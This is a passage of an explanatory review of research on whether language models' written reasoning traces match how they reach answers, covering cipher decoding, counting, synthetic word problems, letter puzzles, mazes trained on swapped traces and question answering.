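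GPT-4's accuracy fell as the number of places grew but recovered for shifts near 25, as we would expect from a model that carries out the shift with some chance of error at each place. It jumped at rot-13, which suggests memorization. It also rose from 26% to 70% as the correct word became more probable. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had already found the effect of probability with whole sentences, where some of GPT-4's wrong decodings were familiar sayings, such as "We are what we repeatedly do."

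Each line of the trace gives one letter, so Prabhakar and colleagues could check whether the letters matched the final word. Each row of this table shows GPT-4's results for 100 words.

| Correct answer | Shift | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable word | rot-4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Probable word | rot-13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
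| Improbable word | rot-4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Improbable word | rot-13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With probable words, GPT-4 reached the right answer after wrong steps in 55% of rot-13 examples and 34% of rot-4 examples. For rot-13, that is 55 of its 70 correct answers. In these cases, GPT-4 can't have produced the final word just by joining the letters from its written steps. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for rot-13 the model could also go straight from the coded word to the answer, because it had seen so much rot-13 text in training.

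When the correct answer in rot-4 was an improbable word, GPT-4 wrote all the letters correctly 21 times, but in 14 of those 21 times it then gave a different word. For example, after writing the letters S, T, A, Z, a model biased toward likely words may answer STAY.

Favouring a common answer over the one the written steps spell out can be sensible when the steps are unreliable. Suppose the steps spell STAZ, each written letter is right 90% of the time, mistakes are spread evenly over the other 25 letters, and STAY is 1,000 times as common an answer as STAZ. The final Z is 0.9 / (0.1 / 25) = 225 times as likely if the true word is STAZ than if it is STAY. The odds are still 1,000 to 225, or more than four to one, in favour of STAY. A model that combines its steps with word frequency this way will often be right about common words, but its trace will not show how it reached the answer.

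The steps still contributed a great deal. When GPT-4 had to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy fell to about the level it reached with no steps, which was zero for most shifts. Its mistakes also showed traces of a method. For shifts from 20 to 23, many wrong letters were what you would get by confusing the two directions, such as moving 20 places forward instead of 20 back or 6 forward. This error is typical of a model that tries to take the shorter route.

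Newer models are much better at this task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to write long traces, was still less accurate when the answer was improbable, with accuracy ranging from 47% to 92%. It did about as well on the rare rot-12 as on rot-13 when the answer was a probable word, but worse on rot-12 when the answer was improbable. Even where its accuracy on the two shifts was nearly identical, it used far more tokens for rot-12. OpenAI hid the text of these traces, so the extra tokens show only that rot-12 took o1 more work.

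*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) used the same task to test prompting methods. When simply asked to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44% of words correctly, GPT-4o 80%, and o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, up to 98%. All the words came from the most probable group, so the results don't show whether o3-mini still does worse on improbable answers.

Something similar happens when grammar and common sense point to different readings of a sentence. In "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", the mailman seats the waiter and the waiter delivers the mail, although we would expect the reverse. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote 360 sentences with up to six clauses nested this way. Half describe plausible events, and the other half keep the same structure but swap the verbs.

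With one or two nested clauses, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences. From three clauses onwards they did better on the plausible ones, and the gap grew with each added clause. At six clauses, Claude correctly answered 80.9% of easy questions, such as "What did the dog do?", about plausible sentences and 43.0% about implausible ones. But when asked what consequence someone's involvement had, the models did worse on plausible sentences (14.8% correct) than on implausible ones (20.4%), perhaps because they relied on familiar associations instead of the events described.

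Turning on Claude's thinking mode narrowed the gap, raising its scores on those easy questions to 94.6% and 91.9%. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences, so writing out steps doesn't always make a model less dependent on what is likely.

Some of the traces show the preference openly. In one sentence, the grammar requires "orbited" as the bicycle's verb, but Gemini's trace settled on "cycled around" because that made sense. In another, the teacher reads the mailman his rights, but Gemini concluded that nobody did so. Claude worked through the same structure and answered correctly in 601 tokens, while DeepSeek needed 3,498. If Gemini did choose the verb by what made sense, its trace accurately records a bad method. These cases can't show how common the problem is, and Madhusudan and colleagues did not count word pairs in any training corpus. They acknowledge that swapping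 the verbs changes both how plausible a sentence is and how often its words occur together.

### Traces that count their own output

We can look more closely at what models write when they can't carry out a task by asking them to count identical items. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the symbols in strings of repeated symbols. They define a model's capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, one of the newest models in the study, reached 317. For 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, turning it on did not change the median capacity but typically used 224 times as many tokens.

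They then read all 697 incorrect traces in their sample and sorted them with help from a language model.

| What happens in the trace | Number of traces |
|---|---|
| The model names an answer before counting, or describes a method without using it | 104 |
| The model counts its own copy of the list, or its own numbering | 247 |
| The model counts but gets the last group wrong, or puts a guessed number into a correct formula | 151 |
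| The model keeps recounting until its token limit, or never delivers the number it found | 195 |

The 247 traces in the second row are a clear example of steps that come from the surrounding text. Once a model has written "The 50th item is a", the next line is easy to predict whether or not the original string has a 51st item. In 96 of these traces, the numbering ran past the true end. One reached 1,000 before the model wrote that this had been a simulation and that it still needed to count the actual string. In another 125, the count stopped at a round number. The pitanga trace describes a tenth fruit in a list of nine, so it may have the same fault, unless the printed list has lost an item.

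In 434 of the 697 traces, the final number can't be derived from the visible steps. Traces with correct answers could be just as uninformative. One model stopped counting at 93 and then answered 198, which was correct. For strings longer than the model's capacity, 30 of the 80 correct answers had no completed count in the trace.

Some of those answers may come from a count inside the network. In six open-weight models, Dai and Fan read the running count from activations in the early layers, getting the exact number right 69% to 96% of the time within each model's capacity. A model could therefore have an approximate count internally and write a trace that had little to do with how it got that count. Some providers also did not show raw traces, which may have contained part of the missing work.

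These failures don't occur in every task with many steps. Reasoning increased the number of swaps through which 12 of 13 models could track objects, by a median factor of 4.6. Each swap is different, so a model can write down where every object is and link that note to a particular point in the series. In a row of identical symbols, a note such as "25 so far" doesn't show which symbol the model had reached.

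### Documents that show procedures

STIM tests whether a token follows common patterns in the corpus. Another approach is to find which training documents made a trace more likely, and check whether they contain the answer or show how to find it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this for two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions that involved simple arithmetic, slopes of lines or linear equations.

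The direct method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes, but that is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f(θ) is the log-probability of the trace and answer being studied, and L(x, θ) is the loss on document x. The gradients ∇f and ∇L measure how f and L change with the parameters, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A large positive value means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the trace more likely. Ruis and colleagues approximated this value for 5 million documents per question.

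They then searched for the answer in the 500 most influential documents. For the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. They counted a reasoning answer as found even if its steps were spread over different documents.

The researchers instead found documents that describe methods. For the slope questions, documents that explain or program the formula (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁) were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that had different numbers. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show this pattern, though the researchers think the layout of the steps explains some of the overlap between slope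 questions.

The arithmetic questions give the best evidence against retrieval. For 13 of the 20, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents from their sample that were not among the most influential. The evidence is weaker for the questions about slopes and equations. A search of part of the sample found answers to only three of their steps, so the models may have had little to retrieve.

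The 5 million documents are also only a small part of the training data, and rarer documents outside the sample might matter more, though Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out the influence of later fine-tuning. Because they chose types of question that the models got right at least 80% of the time, their results concern problems that the models could usually solve, while the clearest evidence for co-occurrence comes from problems where models fail.

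The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A model can learn how to calculate a slope from a document that works one out, and the same document makes the phrases of the method more frequent in the corpus. The model could therefore have a high STIM score and still calculate correctly. The influence of such documents does not prove that a model carries out the procedure, because it might have learned only how a solution usually looks. But knowing how a solution looks would not give the model the right numbers for a new problem, and these models usually got the numbers right.

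Later work has begun to test such links by changing the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces circuits in a network to specific training examples, then uses interventions to check whether those examples affect how the circuits form. It also cites a 2025 study by Qin and colleagues, which found that the complexity and diversity of training data influence whether a model learns shortcuts or systematic rules. A similar experiment on reasoning traces could remove worked slope problems from training while keeping the common phrases, then do the reverse, and compare how much each removal damages the steps.

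## Models trained on correct traces and tested on harder problems

Researchers can also generate all of a model's training data themselves, so they know which problems the model has seen and can make every example trace correct. If the model still writes bad steps, it can't have copied them from bad examples.

### Word problems with checkable steps

iGSM is a set of computer-generated problems that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed to resemble the school arithmetic in GSM8K. The program that writes each problem also records how its quantities depend on each other, so another program can check a model's trace step by step. Puduppully and colleagues give an example, which in plainer English reads:

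- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the small intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does a salt marsh have?

The walruses are irrelevant. The solver has to work out two quantities that the problem never defines. The number of organs in a manatee is the number of its ilea plus the number of its salivary glands, and the number of organs in a salt marsh is the number of manatees there times the number of organs in each.

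All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small. Whenever a result is 23 or more, we subtract 23 until it is between 0 and 22, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16. The generator's own solution, the reference trace, has five steps:

| Quantity | Letter | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | A | 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q | A = 21 |
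| Organs per manatee | m | Q + w = 39, which becomes 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z | A × m = 336, which becomes 14 |

The problem has a dependency graph, with a point for each quantity and an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it. For example, arrows run from Q and w to m, and from A and m to z. No arrow connects the walruses to the answer. The reference trace includes only the quantities that lead to the answer, and it calculates each one after its inputs.

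Puduppully and colleagues count a trace as valid if it passes four checks:

1. Every letter has a definition before the trace uses it.
2. Every step uses exactly the inputs in the dependency graph.
3. The arithmetic is correct modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity asked for.

Suppose a model calculates the organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w, adding the number of manatees in a marsh to the number of ilea in a manatee. Both A and Q are 21, so the step still gives 16 and the final answer is still 14, but the trace fails the second check.

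This check is stricter than ordinary algebra, which would allow swapping Q and A because the problem sets them equal. In other problems, two quantities have the same value only by chance. The checker also ignores how a step combines its inputs, which makes it too lenient. One trace multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. It passed all four checks but gave the wrong answer.

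### Correct answers after invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and had no unnecessary steps. They tested the model on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty. The last two rows of this table follow from their counts.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
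|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers that had an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| All answers that had an invalid trace | 1.2% | 19.8% | 57.6% |
| Invalid traces that led to a correct answer | 41% | 32% | 32% |

The model clearly did more than memorize solutions. Ye and colleagues estimate that problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution templates, even ignoring numbers and wording, and this model trained on about 51 million problems. It also solved most problems with 20 operations, although none of its training problems had more than 15. Writing the steps helped a lot, since a model trained to give only the answer got 24.7% right at 15 operations.

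But a correct answer became weaker evidence of a valid trace as the problems got harder, because the model made more mistakes. The chance that it still reached the correct answer after a mistake stayed at about a third between 20 and 23 operations. Some of those correct answers were luck, since multiplying by zero gives zero and zeros spread through a calculation. A model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

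On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces, none of which failed the arithmetic check. In 48.8% of these traces, the checker found the fault without looking at the problem, usually because it could not parse the trace. The other 51.2% passed every syntactic and arithmetic check and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem.

Nearly all of the less visible faults were steps that used the wrong inputs. There were 377 of these steps, and 234 of them had the right value anyway, as in the manatee example. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. In 20, the wrong value carried through to the end and the answer still came out right. One of these traces had 15 animals in a zoo instead of 6. The problem defined the number of zebra paddocks as 5 more than the number of animals, and the number of cheetah runs as 9 times the difference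 between those two numbers. That difference is 5 whatever the number of animals, so the error cancelled out.

Even if we accept all 234 same-value cases as legitimate algebra, 21.7% of the correct answers at 23 operations still had an invalid trace.

In one trace, a step should have copied the number of classrooms, 0, but copied 17, the value defined just before it. This looks like a co-occurrence heuristic, in which the model picks an input because it is recent. However, the model may have actually used 17 in its computation, in which case the trace faithfully records a mistake. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so we can't tell from their results how many of these steps were confabulated.

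The share of correct answers with invalid traces was similar in a second training run (32%) and after twice as much training (29%). Accuracy varied more, and the second run answered only 47.3% of the 23-operation problems correctly. Ye and colleagues reported that 76.8% of their model's solutions at this level were correct in every step, compared with 39.7% here. A better-trained model may therefore write fewer invalid traces.

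### Do short solutions show planning?

Ye and colleagues noticed that their models almost never calculated a quantity that the answer didn't require. To leave out unneeded quantities, a model has to identify which quantities the answer depends on before reaching it. The researchers concluded that the models plan the solution before writing it.

Probes for whether a given quantity was necessary supported this. Before the model had written its first step, they were right about 95% of the time or more. When a model calculated an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually labelled it as necessary beforehand, so the extra step came from an error the model had already made internally.

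Puduppully and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The training traces never contain unnecessary steps, so the model may have learned by imitation to leave them out. The training questions also always ask for the quantity at the end of the chain of dependencies. A model that always worked towards the end of the chain would write the same short solutions as one that determined what the question required.

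A model trained on traces that calculate every quantity in the problem, in a random valid order, calculated an average of 2.45 unnecessary quantities per trace on problems with 15 operations. It calculated none in 40.2% of its traces, but 37.8% of the problems contained no unnecessary quantities. With the usual training, on traces that include only necessary steps, 99.9% of the model's traces had none. The model therefore leaves out unnecessary steps only if its training examples do.

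That doesn't rule out planning, because a model could learn to plan from examples that require it. When 10% of the training traces left out the unnecessary steps, the model left them out in at least 58% of the problems that had such steps. Necessary quantities appear in both kinds of training trace, which makes them likely choices under greedy decoding, but the model still has to recognise which quantities are necessary.

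The model trained only on complete traces was less accurate than the model trained on short ones at 15 and 20 operations, but more accurate at 23, where it got 68.7% right against 58.0%. Its longer training traces may have helped at 23 operations by giving it practice with longer calculations.

A more direct test keeps the text of a problem and changes the question. If we ask how many salivary glands a manatee has, the numbers of organs per manatee and per salt marsh become unnecessary. Ye and colleagues had tried this and found fewer than 0.5 unnecessary quantities per trace. Puduppully and colleagues repeated the test and generated larger problems with more irrelevant sentences. The table shows how many correctly answered problems had at least one unnecessary quantity in the trace.

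| Problems generated with 20 operations | Original question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| With more irrelevant sentences | 1.3% | 9.6% |

Of the unnecessary quantities the model added, 89–97% were on the path to the original question, although only 18–28% of those it could have added were. In the manatee problem, the model tends to go on to calculate the organs but almost never calculates the walruses.

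Puduppully and colleagues conclude that short solutions depend on how the questions are posed and are not good evidence of planning. They are right that the original test could not separate the two explanations. But a model that ignored the question would fail most of the new ones, and this model solved 84% of the standard problems and 69% of the larger ones without unnecessary steps. It seems to adapt to the question most of the time, but sometimes tends to continue along the path it would have followed in training.

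### Letter puzzles outside the training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) found much sharper failures on a simpler task. Their system, DataAlchemy, builds problems from short strings of letters and two operations. F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. For APPL followed by F1 and F2, the correct trace contains the intermediate step NCCY, with F2 still to be applied, and the answer is CCYN.

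They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch, and fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of data. They then changed the task, length or format of the problems. This table shows how often the two fine-tuned models' output exactly matched the correct output.

| Change from the training examples | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
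| None | 100% | 100% |
| Familiar operations in a new combination | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One or both operations new | 0% | 0% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the problem | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the problem | 1.09% | 0.22% |

The models trained from scratch did much the same. One trained only on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong. For example, given the five-letter string IGLLQ, it wrote a four-letter answer.

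In the wrong traces, the models repeated patterns from training. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then listed F2 as the remaining operation and answered HFCU. The correct answer was HUSP, because moving each letter 13 places twice returns it to the original.

When the same kind of model received F2 followed by F1, all of its answers were right but all of its traces were wrong. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so the model could follow the order it had seen in training and still answer correctly. When the researchers paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, so that the order mattered, the accuracy of both answers and traces fell to 0%.

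Some of these failures are weak evidence about reasoning. A model that was never trained on F2 has no information about what the label means, and neither would a person who had seen only examples of F1. In another test, a model trained on strings of the letters A to M had to process strings of N to Z. These letters are arbitrary symbols to a model trained from scratch, and its training may have included no example of what an operation does to them. The noise tests also combine two changes, since deleting a letter or an operation alters the problem as well as its format.

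New combinations of familiar operations are a fairer test. One model was trained from scratch on F1–F1, F1–F2 and F2–F1, then tested on F2–F2. It wrote the correct intermediate step every time but got only 0.01% of the answers right. Those correct answers came from strings like ANAN, which F1 and F2 both turn into NANA. About 0.006% of possible four-letter strings (26 of 456,976) behave this way.

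This model could have used a surface cue, because every problem containing F2 in its training data has an answer with each letter shifted 13 places in the alphabet and the first letter moved to the end. The model can learn that rule without applying the second operation to the string it has just written. Zhao and colleagues similarly conclude that it copied the most similar combination from its training data. Such shortcuts are much harder to find in iGSM, because its problems combine operations in billions of ways.

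The variety of the training data may therefore matter more than how far the test problems are from it. Zhao and colleagues emphasise distance, and prove that with high probability

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × TV + sampling error

B is the largest possible loss. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of training and test problems, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For a new combination or length, TV is 1, so the right-hand side is at least 2B. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is consistent with any result. Problems with 20 operations in iGSM also have a TV of 1 from the training problems, and that model answered 83.3% of them correctly.

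Zhao and colleagues report that models quickly overcame most of their failures on new operations after fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the unseen data. They regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. But a few examples would also be enough if the model had mainly lacked information, such as what a label means or that two known operations can occur together. Fine-tuning worked less well for letters in unfamiliar orders, where accuracy recovered quickly only if the new training strings closely resembled the test strings. Answers and steps also improved at different rates, which fits Zhao and colleagues' view that the model had not learned a single procedure for producing both.

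### Do the results carry over to larger models?

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. Goedecke also argues that the letter task only requires applying a fixed rule, so a model has no reason to try an approach, write "wait" and change direction, as reasoning models often do. A third objection is that people also often reason badly outside the fields they know.

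The current version of the paper partly answers the objection about size. Models with up to 3 billion parameters learned faster but failed in the same ways, as did two fine-tuned models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. However, those two were fine-tuned for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in a narrow format. That much repetition could teach even a capable model to follow one template, so their failures don't show what they could have done with a written explanation of F1 and F2. With written instructions, o3-mini could decode nearly all the common words in the shift ciphers described earlier.

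Single examples are weak evidence for or against a model's ability to reason. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes one from Zhao and colleagues, in which a Gemini model worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then called it a normal year. The reporter gave the same question to GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both answered correctly.

Ye and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o made some of the same mistakes as their small models, such as calculating unnecessary quantities or trying to calculate a quantity before its inputs were ready. Those models are now old, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against assuming their results apply to the newest models without testing those models directly. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), every researcher interviewed accepted that negative results, especially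 from smaller open models, may not hold for the latest systems.

Those systems can combine steps in ways that don't appear in their training examples. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. But OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the trace, so outsiders can't check whether the original steps were valid.

Other recent experiments test whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each part uses the result of the previous one. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's accuracy on chains of three to five parts if the model had first trained on some two-part chains. Without any two-part examples, its accuracy did not improve, even though it could solve the parts separately.

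*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar limit in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed only one skill, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two together. In contrast, Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* acknowledges the conflict between these findings.

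*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used string operations from the study by Yuan and colleagues, which are closer to DataAlchemy's. Models first trained on worked examples, then were rewarded only for a correct final string. The second stage substantially improved accuracy on nested operations of different depths. A step-by-step check like the one for iGSM would be needed to show whether the traces also became more valid.

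## Models trained on wrong or scrambled traces

Researchers can train a model on wrong or scrambled traces and check whether it answers less accurately than a model trained on correct ones. If it answers just as well after training on steps that don't fit the problem, the meaning of the steps can't be what helps.

This test needs three models: one trained on correct traces, one on mismatched traces and one on answers alone. Suppose the first two both solve 80% of problems. If the answers-only model solves 10%, traces help even when they don't match the problem. If it also solves 80%, the task doesn't require traces, and the experiment can't show what makes them useful.

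The simplest way to get mismatched traces is to swap them at random between problems. Each trace T is still a correct solution to some problem, but it is independent of the problem X it now accompanies, so P(T | X) = P(T). A model that learns this data perfectly will ignore the problem when it writes its trace. The trace is confabulated by design, because its steps look like a solution but are no evidence of how the model found its answer.

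If a model trained on wrong or scrambled traces scores as well as one trained on correct traces, meaningful steps aren't necessary for the task. The model trained on correct traces may still use its own traces, because the two models may reach their answers in different ways. Researchers have to edit that model's traces after training to find out whether it does.

### Mazes with traces from other mazes

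Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, made this comparison with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The model has to write a path from a start cell to a goal, and its training traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell n that it might explore, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. If a cell is 3 steps from the start, and the goal is 4 columns across and 2 rows up, then f = 3 + 6 = 9. The algorithm always explores the cell with the lowest f next. Its trace has a "create" line for each cell it adds to its list of candidates and a "close" line for each cell it explores.

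A validator program replays each trace and rejects any that enters a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the list, stops before the goal or leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some trained on mazes without loops, made with Wilson's algorithm, and others on grids with randomly placed walls. The table shows how often each model found a working path in 1,000 new mazes of each kind.

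| Test mazes | Wilson-trained, no trace | Wilson-trained, correct traces | Wilson-trained, swapped traces | Random-wall-trained, correct traces | Random-wall-trained, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 44.6% | 51.0% |
| Depth-first (long corridors) | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Drunkard's walk (open caves) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 62.1% | 95.4% |
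| Random walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% | 89.1% |

The swapped-trace models never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the models trained on correct traces, and sometimes much better. On Wilson mazes, training on swapped traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%, so the traces helped even though they did not match the problems.

Models trained on correct traces did learn to write valid ones. When the Wilson-trained model found a path through a Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. On harder problems, correct answers were less likely to have valid traces, as in iGSM. In a separate run with 50,000 training mazes, 87.9% of correct paths had a valid trace when the search was as long as those in training, but only 51.8% did when the search was longest.

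Models trained on swapped traces may do much better on open caves because a correct search is hard to write. The random-wall model trained on correct traces made formatting errors in about 31% of its traces, compared with 4% for the one trained on swapped traces. Models trained on correct traces also often kept writing until they reached their 32,000-token limit. A model trained on swapped traces can write any typical search before giving its path, so an unfamiliar maze is less likely to cause these failures.

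After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on random-wall mazes, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson-trained model also became more accurate on Wilson mazes, but about 98% of its traces were still valid.

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy dipped for the mixtures and recovered when all the traces were swapped, which they take as a sign that consistency matters more than meaning. But a model trained on a mixture may also have to learn two methods, with fewer examples of each. It would read the path from the trace when the trace matches the problem, and find the path some other way when it doesn't.

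It is less clear why swapped traces help at all. They might give the network extra positions at which to compute, and they might also teach it useful facts about grids, such as which coordinates are next to each other. Training a model on swapped traces and then making it answer without one would help separate these explanations.

The benefit of swapped traces disappeared in a larger model that already had general training. After fine-tuning on 50,000 Wilson mazes, Qwen3-8B solved 99.7% of new ones when trained on answers alone, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped traces. On depth-first mazes the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%, so only the correct traces helped. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their main finding, because training on swapped traces greatly improved on the original model's 1.3%. But training on answers alone improved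 on it slightly more.

### Word problems with swapped or shuffled steps

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swap in iGSM, the word problems whose steps a program can check. They also made versions of the training traces in which they shuffled the tokens of the first sentences together as one block and left the remaining sentences intact. None of the models trained on swapped or shuffled traces wrote a valid trace. The table shows how often they gave the correct answer.

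| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
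| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces scored 81.7%, lower than the 87.6% for no trace. Most of the test problems in that column are short, and the network can solve those without writing anything useful. The swapped-trace model got nearly every problem with up to four operations right, but only 36.6% of those with ten. Beyond the training range, it did little better than the 15% it would have scored by always answering 0. Matching each swapped trace to the problem's number of operations made no real difference.

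In one problem, each bass has 11 of a certain bone, each shark has the same number of another bone, and the question is how many bones a shark has. The swapped-trace model wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, all equal to 0, and then correctly answered 11. For a problem about lizards in a zoo, it wrote the same three steps with different letters and correctly answered 7. Puduppully and colleagues call such a trace "pure ritual". The model writes it because solutions in its training data had that form, and the answer comes from computation that the text doesn't show.

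Partly shuffled traces are different because they still contain the problem's numbers and end in readable steps. In one example, a street has 22 shops of one chain and 14 of another, for a total of 13 modulo 23. The model wrote an unreadable shuffled block that included 22, 14 and 13. It then copied the total, 13, into its first readable sentence and correctly multiplied it by 4 in the next to get 6. The model had worked out the early quantities without writing a proper step for any of them.

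This probably explains why shuffling 10% of the trace doesn't reduce accuracy. It hides only the first few quantities, and a network this size can handle about five operations internally, as the results from the model trained without traces show. With 30% shuffled, the model has to get more values right before the readable steps begin, and accuracy at 15 operations falls to 74.9%. That is still three times the 24.7% of the model trained without traces, so an invalid trace can improve accuracy a lot. When the whole trace is shuffled, the model does worse than with no trace.

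Training on swapped traces still worked for unfamiliar mazes but not for longer word problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the new mazes change the layout within a grid of fixed size, while a longer word problem needs more operations that depend on one another. When a problem needs more of these operations than the network can do in one pass, the network has to write down intermediate results, and steps from another problem can't hold those results. A direct test would be to give the models trained on swapped maze traces mazes that need longer searches than any in training. The explanation doesn't account for why swapped traces raised accuracy so much on familiar mazes but slightly lowered it on familiar word problems.

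### Wrong facts in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested whether the pattern holds for pretrained models and ordinary language. In one example, the question is where a man worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace names the question type ("during") and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The wrong trace names another type and quotes another job, but it is paired with the same correct answer.

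The researchers fine-tuned models on CoTemp (questions like this one), MARCO (real search queries), and bAbI (short reasoning exercises). The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Dataset | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
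| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Models trained on wrong traces did better than models trained on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse in the other four. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't reliably improve answers, and suggest that the models learn the structure of a trace but not its meaning.

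The "no trace" column makes the result less surprising. Traces of either kind helped substantially only for Qwen on MARCO. In the other comparisons, the models could apparently find the answer in the passage without writing steps, so correct traces could add little. CoTemp has 950 test questions, so a difference of three or four points there could also be chance.

The wrong training traces may also have been partly correct. By the researchers' scoring, the two smaller models trained on wrong CoTemp facts still retrieved the right fact in 57% and 74% of their test traces. On bAbI the figure was 0%, as we would expect if the models had learned to quote wrong facts.

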